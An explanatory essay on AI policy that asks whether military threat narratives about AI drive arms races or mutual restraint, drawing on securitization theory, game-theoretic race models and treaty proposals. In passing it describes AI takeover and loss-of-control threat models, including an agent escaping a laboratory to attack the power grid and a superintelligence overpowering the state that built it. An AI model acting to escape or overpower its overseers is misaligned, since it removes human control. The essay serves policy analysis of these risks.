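# Military threat narratives in AI policy: do they produce restraint or an arms race?

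## What is a military threat narrative, and what can it lead a government to do?

A military threat narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public account that presents AI as a danger to the security of a state, or of humanity, and calls on governments to act. Some people who want tighter control of AI expect such accounts to persuade governments where milder warnings have failed. Others expect governments to react by building AI faster. They disagree partly because speakers have different dangers in mind.

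In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, wrote in *Wired* about a "digital arms race with China" in which the United States risked falling behind. He wrote that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes the article in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He notes that Roper wanted the military to use AI safely, but wanted speed above all.

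Three years later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a very short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its signatories wanted governments to treat that risk as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention China or any other adversary. It is one of the 25 American texts that *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses.

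Roper uses the rival framing, in which the danger is that an adversary gets powerful AI first. An official who accepts this framing will want the United States to have more AI, and soon. The 2023 statement uses the technology framing, in which the danger is the technology itself, whoever builds it. That gives an official as much reason to worry about a laboratory in California as about one in Beijing, and a faster American program would not address that worry.

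### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations theorists around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Stritzel (2007) quotes their definition of securitization as a successful "speech act", meaning that people bring it about by speaking and being believed.

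A speaker first presents something as a threat to survival and identifies what needs protection, which the theorists call the referent object and which is usually the state. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains the legitimacy to act in ways that ordinary politics would not allow, such as in secret or without the usual constraints. Until then, the issue is open to debate and to trade-offs with other goods. Afterwards, politics has moved "beyond the established rules of the game", a Copenhagen School phrase quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

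A 2024 recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, fits the scheme well. The commission proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The program would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The commission is the speaker, the threat is China developing it first, the thing to protect is the United States, the audience is Congress, and the exceptional measure is the crash program. Until Congress agrees, the commission has only made what the theorists call a securitizing move.

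Much AI policy doesn't require securitization. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that aviation and pharmaceutical companies are subject to comparable rules. But they think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability.

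The theory does not settle whether a threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells state that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people. Wæver makes the point more strongly, calling security a quality "not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). A government can therefore mobilise against a nonexistent danger or ignore a real one.

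Audiences also differ in what they are ready to believe. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, Scharre said that defense experts in Washington take detailed scenarios of nuclear war with China very seriously. If he brings up an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and takes down the power grid, they tell him he has watched too many movies. This is one insider's impression, and he expected the experts' attitude to change, since the same people had once laughed at drone swarms. Still, it suggests that the rival framing started with an advantage among those who plan for war.

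The vocabulary also varies within a single government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a language of threat, with an identifiable enemy and an urgent need for exceptional action, from a language of risk, in which harms are diffuse and officials manage them over the long term. They tagged passages in each text by theme and counted the tags. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another body that advised the President and Congress, militarization made up 10.67 percent of the tags and regulation 3.34 percent. In Biden's order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. The commission's report also mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to the institutions' different mandates, and perhaps to the party in power. Their sample is small, and counts of what officials wrote about AI are weak evidence of what they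 did about it.

### Protecting a nation and protecting humanity

Most securitization takes place between states. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) repeats the Copenhagen School's explanation that states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who warns of a danger to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. The article is about attempts to securitize at that larger scale anyway. In the sense that matters for AI, macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to protect is humanity as a whole.

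Most of the scientific and technical statements that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined are of this kind. Exceptions include a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which casts China as a threat to the "free world". The more common kind of claim is hard to act on because there is no world government, so the major powers have to agree among themselves. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied earlier attempts and found that rivalries between these powers were the main reason such attempts failed.

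Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, also raise an objection of principle. They doubt that the language of security can be extended from the nation to the species without keeping old habits of thought, such as dividing us from them. That language took its modern form around the 1940s, as ministries of war gave way to institutions of "national security". Somebody has to decide what humanity is and what its protection requires, and Hobson and Corry fear that the powerful will decide and present their own interests as everyone's. They also worry about the move from threats to risks, because a government that wants to secure people against every condition that might one day lead to catastrophe has no obvious place to stop. Hobson and Corry are warning about a tendency and do not test their warnings on any actual AI policy, but the warnings are still a reason not to assume that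 an appeal to humanity is harmless because it names no national enemy.

The rival framing is only loosely tied to protecting the nation, and the technology framing to protecting humanity. For example, a government may worry, purely for its own citizens' sake, that AI will help terrorists make a biological weapon. It might then require developers within its borders to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make people in other countries safer too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude from cases like this that the effect of securitization depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures it chooses.

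### The security dilemma and the arms race

Even a government that only wants to protect itself can make matters worse. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in 1978 that many of the steps a state takes to become safer leave other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. The scholar Charles Glaser added that a rival's loss of security is not bad in itself, since it may deter the rival from attacking, but it becomes a problem when the rival responds.

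Both sides can then end up worse off. They may spend heavily and return to the balance they started from, or they may change warfare for the worse. Scharre's example of the second is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered from a weapon that gave neither a significant advantage. With AI, Scharre worries about speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people but chose badly. Each side might automate more than it wanted to in order to keep up.

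"Arms race" is a narrower term, and Scharre denies that it fits AI competition. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of competition between them rather than domestic politics. The states must also be roughly comparable in capability and have closely linked foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

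Scharre accepts that the United States and China are comparable and competing, but he objects to calling their AI competition an arms race. He regards AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and he points to how little of the defense budget goes to it. An outside estimate put US defense research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He held the same view in October 2025, when, according to the summary of his podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition". In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to agree with him about AI competition as a whole, while allowing that it could contain an arms race in military uses of AI.

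The argument about money has since weakened. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the current year's budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the request would raise the budget of a single office for autonomous warfare from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a nearly identical sum as covering autonomy, drone platforms and logistics, so not all of the money is for AI. A further $46 billion would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. Together, the two items make up nearly 7 percent of the request.

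However, most of the new money requested for autonomy is in a separate $350 billion package that Congress had not approved by mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), and the House had proposed $60 billion in its place. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify record spending, which sounds like the rivalry in Wallace's definition. But the committee also puts defense at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average. If Congress approved the full request, American military spending would grow much faster than Wallace's threshold, but his test would also require abnormal growth in a second country, caused by the rivalry. Scharre's point about the nature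 of AI does not depend on the budget.

He cares about the label for a practical reason. In a 2019 article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2019), he argued that the real danger for each country is the perception of a race, which may push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. If he is right, a threat narrative can do damage even when it describes the competition inaccurately.

### Four possible results

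A government that comes to see AI as a military threat has more choices than to race or to hold back. Broadly, it can do any of the following:

- It can race, building faster in order to stay ahead, as Britain and Germany did with their navies before the First World War.
- It can agree with its rivals on joint restraint, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did when they renounced germ weapons.
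- It can deny the technology to others, a policy known as non-proliferation, as the nuclear powers did through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and as some scholars now propose to do with advanced AI chips.
- It can attack a rival's program, as the United States and Israel are widely thought to have done with Stuxnet, a piece of malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

Force of the last kind is a preventive attack if it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. A preemptive attack responds to a threat the attacker believes is imminent. Writers on AI often call preventive attacks "preemptive", for example when they discuss strikes on the data centers of a country that is close to a decisive lead.

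A government can pursue more than one of these policies at once. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons but shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting them. Hatz summarises a 2025 AI strategy by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that combines racing, denial and the possibility of attack. The United States would use AI to become more competitive, keep dangerous systems away from rogue actors, and rely on the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields.

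The motive behind a measure does not always predict its effect. For example, Washington could order AI companies to guard the weights of their best models (the learned numbers that make a model work) to stop China from copying them and catching up. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect that such an order would also keep the models from criminals and terrorists. They see a precedent in the closure of the American biological weapons program, which was meant to reduce the risk that adversaries would acquire such weapons and also lowered the risk of biological attack worldwide.

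## Why might a threat narrative speed up an arms race?

Talk of a race in AI may help to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) discussed this worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, when people were increasingly describing AI development as a race. They consider the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. Either the narrative or the race can occur without the other.

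American legislators could drop a safety rule because they believe China is about to overtake the United States, even if no Chinese laboratory is close. Two laboratories that really are equally advanced may also cut their testing short, even if no politician has ever mentioned a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh give corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict as examples of potential harms. They also look for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

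A threat narrative can bring about an arms race only if officials who hear it become afraid of losing, the fear makes them less careful, and the rival responds in kind. That response leaves both sides less able to agree on limits.

### From fear of losing to a faster race

In its strongest form, the rival framing holds that the country that comes second to superintelligence loses its independence, whereas a company that comes second in an ordinary technology market only earns less money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's short version of the idea, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a warning from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more that humans lose control of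 AI altogether.

Fear of losing makes people less careful because precautions take time. Rendall and colleagues point out that building powerful AI is quicker and easier without regard for safety. A race would take time, money and researchers away from alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the 2019 article that CNAS excerpted, Scharre wrote that countries rushing to win endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

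Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this behaviour in an online game. Their analysis covers 338 people who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who had got further won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. That risk rose with how often they had played Unsafe, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

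The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the ceiling was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but the opponent's last move did. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next rose by more than 80 percent if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, so the study's title puts the weaker result first.

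Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards, and they caution against reading them as causal. The risk in their game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the players' behavior fit the race argument, even though nobody had told them a story about a dangerous enemy.

A state may respond to a rival before the rival has done anything. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, notes that when American companies warn Washington about China, Beijing hears the warnings too. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the country behind in AI would be permanently subject to the country ahead, they would logically try to catch up or to stop the other side. Werner describes a loop in which the more the West presents AI as a winner-take-all contest, the more China feels compelled to hurry, and China's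 hurry then makes the Western account look justified.

Werner's evidence for the Chinese half of the loop is indirect. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in making chips, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Werner presents the restrictions as retaliation for American controls on chip exports. They show China reacting to American actions, and it is hard to tell how much American rhetoric contributed.

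Agreements also become harder to reach. Rendall and colleagues expect states in a race to keep more secrets, which would make it harder to cooperate on safety research or debate the dangers publicly. A government that has told its citizens the other side must not win will also find it awkward to explain sharing research with that side.

The technology framing may set off the same process. An editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it so that they can benefit from it and control it. A general who hears that AI could overpower humanity also hears that AI would be powerful. The effect then depends largely on whether the audience believes that anyone could control such a machine, because someone who doubts it would see little to gain from building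 it first.

### A model of safety and speed

The mathematics of the argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by giving up some safety. The model has these variables:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is high, skill matters a great deal and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
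- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk.

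Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the project succeeds with probability s and a rival's success is worth e less to the team than its own. But the cut also adds danger in cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε × 1/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal. At that point, a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The resulting safety level is s = µ/(en), or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

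With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero, even though the technology is the same, because the teams mind losing half as much. If e stays at 1 and a third team joins, the chance of disaster rises to two in three. A threat narrative in the rival framing could therefore raise the chance of disaster in two ways, by making a rival's success seem worse and by persuading more states to enter the race.

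In the model, teams also become more dangerous as they learn more about one another, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. In the two-team case with e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, one in three if each team knows only its own, and five in twelve, or about 42 percent, if everyone knows everything. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks. Once all capabilities are public, so does a strong team with a rival close behind. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves, but it is always safest for them to know nothing.

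This matters because speakers who spread a threat narrative usually say how close the rival is. In the version with full information, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not model mistaken beliefs, but the same rule suggests that a leader who thinks its lead is half its true size would take half the precautions it would take if it knew the truth. American officials made this kind of error about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

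The model leaves out a lot. Chance fixes each team's capability, so a team cannot improve it by spending more, which is what most people who warn of a rival want their government to do. The teams also do not bargain, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust and joint projects could move them away from the dangerous equilibrium. The model is best read as showing that teams can make a disaster likely even when they all want to avoid one.

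### When the country behind gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team is equally hostile and chance decides who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when a leading state and a laggard deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard cuts corners on safety and gambles for advantage.

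A threat narrative that increases hostility could therefore make a patient laggard reckless, even if what each country can build stays the same. When the countries are hostile, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. So a small lead over a frightened rival may be more dangerous than no lead, though a very large lead might be safer if it leaves the rival too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile.

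According to the paper, when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, attempts to make those technologies safer may achieve less than expected, or even backfire, because states become more willing to use them.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument for racing on grounds of safety in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which casts China as a threat to the "free world". He expects AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He thinks superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset, and he fears that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. On these assumptions, China has a strong reason to build superintelligence, and no one else would stop if America slowed down.

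Aschenbrenner believes researchers can solve alignment but will need time during the most dangerous period, when AI is improving very fast. If the United States is only two months ahead then, it cannot stop for six months without handing the lead to a government that may not stop, whereas a two-year lead would let it spend six months on safety and still be first. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Washington could also use that lead to negotiate an international safety regime.

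The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives him some support. In its full-information version, the winner is safer the further ahead it is, and a leader with a large enough lead takes no risks. But the leading team in that model gets its lead by luck. The United States would have to build one by going faster, and its rival could see this and respond.

Gideon Futerman objected in 2024 that the plan in Aschenbrenner's essay secures a nation at humanity's expense. By his count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and when it describes a threat to survival, the threat is usually China. Drawing on Sears's study of earlier failures, Futerman expects great-power rivalry to again obstruct the shared measures that might keep everyone safe, such as a moratorium or a single international project, because they require governments to trust a country they have described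 as a mortal enemy.

Futerman also doubts that a government with a lead in AI would use it to slow down. To build that lead, the government would have to convince its own security establishment that AI supremacy is a matter of national survival, and then persuade the same people to slow down. He points to the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb program that prompted it had failed. In his view, the essay helps create the race it claims to describe.

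This objection about giving up the lead weakens Aschenbrenner's case more than the word count does, because a lead helps with safety only if the people who hold it are willing to give some of it up. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, even as it pursues "global AI dominance". They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. But Futerman admits he has not shown that governments would agree to protect humanity together. If they would not, Aschenbrenner could still argue that somebody will be ahead and that it should be a democracy.

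### What happens to regulation

A country can use its lead to work on safety only if the lead lasts. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI are too short for that, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The figure comes from the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, so it is no longer recent, and it compares finished models without showing who could build the next one sooner. If it is roughly right, though, the gap is in the range where *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a hostile laggard will gamble.

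Abiri mainly examines the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters value every extra month of speed above any reduction in risk from oversight. He cites Vice President Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, in which Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation. Supporters of the ban said the United States would lose to China without it.

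The belief depends on three assumptions, and Abiri rejects them all. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, which the shrinking gap contradicts. The second is that rules seriously slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment, though he acknowledges that much of the research on this question concerns environmental law. The third is that a country with fewer safeguards is more secure. He thinks it would be less secure, since it would lose protections such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which makes it harder for a small group to build a biological weapon.

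Unlike many critics of race talk, Abiri accepts that AI poses real problems for national security. He asks whether deregulation solves them and concludes that security is a reason for stronger rules. He is less able to show that security language causes deregulation, because politicians who already dislike regulation and companies that want to avoid oversight may just find China a convenient argument. Congress also did not enact the ban, even though its supporters had framed it as a way to beat China.

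A threat narrative can do harm even without a race, because a legislature can weaken its own safety rules in response to a rumour about a foreign laboratory. If other countries then relax their rules to keep up, they are racing, at least to loosen regulation.

### Do words matter, or only incentives?

A sceptic can accept the models and still deny that rhetoric makes much difference. On this view, states race because powerful AI promises wealth and military strength, and speeches only reflect what governments already want. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that race rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it aims for global leadership in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject a formal version of this view. It holds that if each state does better by racing whatever the other does, both will race, and milder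 language will not stop them. Their main objection is that one state's choice affects the other's, because racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well.

Incentives also depend on beliefs. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, how much teams cut safety depends on how much they mind losing and, in the full-information version, on how close the rival is. People who spread threat narratives are trying to change officials' beliefs about both. In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, Unsafe paid more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did, yet players' choices depended on the opponent's last move.

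The sceptic has a stronger case when the beliefs are true. If a rival's victory would be close to a catastrophe, a speaker who says so has informed the government, and some extra risk may be worth taking to prevent that victory, depending largely on what the rival wants.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, which describes the security dilemma, two sides that mainly want to be safe each take the other's weapons as proof of hostility and arm further, as the European powers are often said to have done before 1914. Threats make this worse, and reassurance can help. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state advances because it thinks the others are too weak or too timid to resist, as Hitler did in the 1930s. Firmness can help in that case, while reassurance makes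 things worse. Jervis thought that neither model fits every conflict. Governments have trouble telling which one applies, and a policy that works in one can be disastrous in the other.

The sceptic is mostly right if China fits the deterrence model. A Chinese government set on dominating others through AI would press ahead whatever Americans said, and keeping quiet about it would only delay the response. But if China fits the spiral model, the speed of its program depends partly on how much it fears the United States, and American speeches about winning will add to that fear.

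Rendall and colleagues lean toward the spiral explanation. They observe that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also cite a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If that is correct, the talk came before the race and cannot simply be a report of one. But a government could keep such a program secret, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been warning about race rhetoric for years before reaching this conclusion. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold.

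Even the deterrence model gives limited support to a race for superintelligence. To deter an aggressor, a state needs only enough strength to convince it that an attack would fail. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have much more than this. A weapon that could overcome a nuclear deterrent would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, and would leave China unable to resist. If the Chinese government believed Washington was close to such an advantage, it would have good reason to speed up its own program, whether it was aggressive or wanted only to be safe.

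## Why might a threat narrative lead rivals to hold back together?

The prospect of a weapon that could overcome a nuclear deterrent gives states a reason to race, but it may also give them a reason to agree that nobody should build it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same assumptions as Aschenbrenner and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence is coming and would decide wars should prefer an agreement with China to a race against it, though they do not try to prove either belief.

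If this argument is right, people who want restraint can accept that AI could be a decisive weapon and add that the winner would be in danger too.

### The argument step by step

In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. States understand this, and they put their own survival first.
3. A race would therefore bring serious risks of war, of losing control of the system, and of wrecking the winner's own political order.
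4. Because of these risks, each state would rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it alone.
5. Each state can check well enough whether the other is building it.

If all five hold, both states can hold back and neither gains by cheating.

For the claim about military advantage to hold, Katzke and Futerman think progress would have to come in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual improvement. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

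A nuclear-armed rival would see a US project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk of war. China might not understand the significance of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. Washington might hide its program, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might expect to win, which would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. This complicates Aschenbrenner's case, because a lead long enough to allow six months of safety work may also be long enough to frighten China into an attack.

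Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would be both worse and more likely if AI gave a state a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it, and a sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

The political danger is that the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also push the work into secrecy, leaving the public little chance to influence it. This should trouble Americans who want to race to protect democracy. It may matter less to a leader who expects to be one of the people in control, and the Chinese government has no liberal democracy to lose.

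The argument depends mostly on step 4. Katzke and Futerman write that if racing carries a "non-negligible probability" of these harms, both states would prefer that neither builds superintelligence. But a non-negligible probability is not enough, because a government might accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for permanent safety from its rival. The danger has to be large compared with the benefit of winning, and the decisive advantage that the argument assumes would increase both.

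Mateusz, who wrote on the forum LessWrong for Convergence Analysis, where Katzke works, doubts that either side could gain a decisive advantage. He notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose its will. Without a decisive advantage for either side, a race could leave both in a nuclear-style standoff with more dangerous weapons. He adds that AI could cause a catastrophe without being a reliable tool of conquest. A leader who believed both that AI could be catastrophic and that it could not reliably deliver victory would have the least reason to race.

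### Two kinds of dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, illustrates it with nuclear weapons. A state loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from its opponent if it gets them first. A state that builds alone therefore ends up with 1 and its opponent with −2, while if both build, each ends up with −1. Building is better for each state whatever the opponent does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

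Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which a state does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. *Against racing to AGI* ranks the outcomes in the same order, with 5 for each state if nobody races and 3 for a state that races alone.

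Other researchers disagree. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would give the most economic growth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it, because letting the other side go first looks worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), however, uses a model in which the harms of a race can exceed the benefits of winning it, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium.

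Much of this disagreement is about assumptions. The same model can produce either dilemma, depending on how likely a disaster is and how much each side fears defeat.

### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose two equally capable states each decide once whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 0. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth −20, and a disaster is worth −100 to each state. The chance of disaster is p if one state races and 2p if both do. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning, for an average payoff of −5.

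The table shows what one state can expect from each choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −20(1 − p) − 100p = −20 − 80p |
| **Race** | 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p | −5(1 − 2p) − 100(2p) = −5 − 190p |

If the rival holds back, racing is better as long as 10 − 110p is more than 0, which means p is below 10/110, or 9.1 percent. If the rival races, racing is better as long as −5 − 190p is more than −20 − 80p. That means p is below 15/110, or 13.6 percent. So there are three ranges:

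- **Below 9.1 percent**, racing is always best, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- **From 9.1 to 13.6 percent**, each state holds back only if it expects the other to, and they are in a trust dilemma.
- **Above 13.6 percent**, holding back is always best, even if the other side races.

Suppose a threat narrative convinces both governments that defeat would be much worse, −60 instead of −20. If the rival holds back, the payoffs don't change, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. The lower threshold therefore stays at 9.1 percent. If the rival races, holding back is now worth −60(1 − p) − 100p, or −60 − 40p. Racing is worth −25(1 − 2p) − 200p, or −25 − 150p, since the average of winning and losing has fallen to −25. Racing is better until p reaches 35/110, so the upper threshold rises to 31.8 percent.

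Fear of the technology, which the technology framing encourages, instead favors restraint. A government that raises its estimate of p moves toward the range where it holds back whatever its rival does. If it comes to see the disaster as worse, at −200 instead of −100, the thresholds fall to 4.8 and 7.1 percent.

In this example, states that fear their rival can still hold back, but restraint depends on trust over a much wider range of p, and each state needs more of that trust. At p = 12 percent, the states face a trust dilemma with either set of numbers. If losing is worth −20, a state that holds back does 3.2 better than by racing if its rival also holds back, and 1.8 worse if its rival races. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 1.8/(1.8 + 3.2), or 36 percent. If losing is worth −60, it does 21.8 worse when its rival races, and that threshold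 rises to 87 percent.

Katzke and Futerman expect states to need less confidence that their rivals will hold back as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to a race. That is true if the race becomes more dangerous and nothing else changes. When governments become more afraid of defeat, mutual restraint also becomes more attractive relative to a race, but a state that holds back alone suffers even more than states that race, so it needs more trust in its rivals before it will hold back.

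Saying that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world may do more harm than warning about defeat, because it raises the value of winning and may turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If winning is worth 20 and losing is back at −20, racing is always best up to 16.7 percent, and there is no range in which trust makes a difference.

The type of dilemma also determines what an agreement has to do. In a trust dilemma, each state mainly needs good evidence that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, so an agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing the state that races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* rejects voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

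### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a possible agreement article by article. The preamble uses the technology framing. It warns that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people" and names no adversary. The United States and China would lead the coalition through a council in which each has a veto, and they would press other countries to join.

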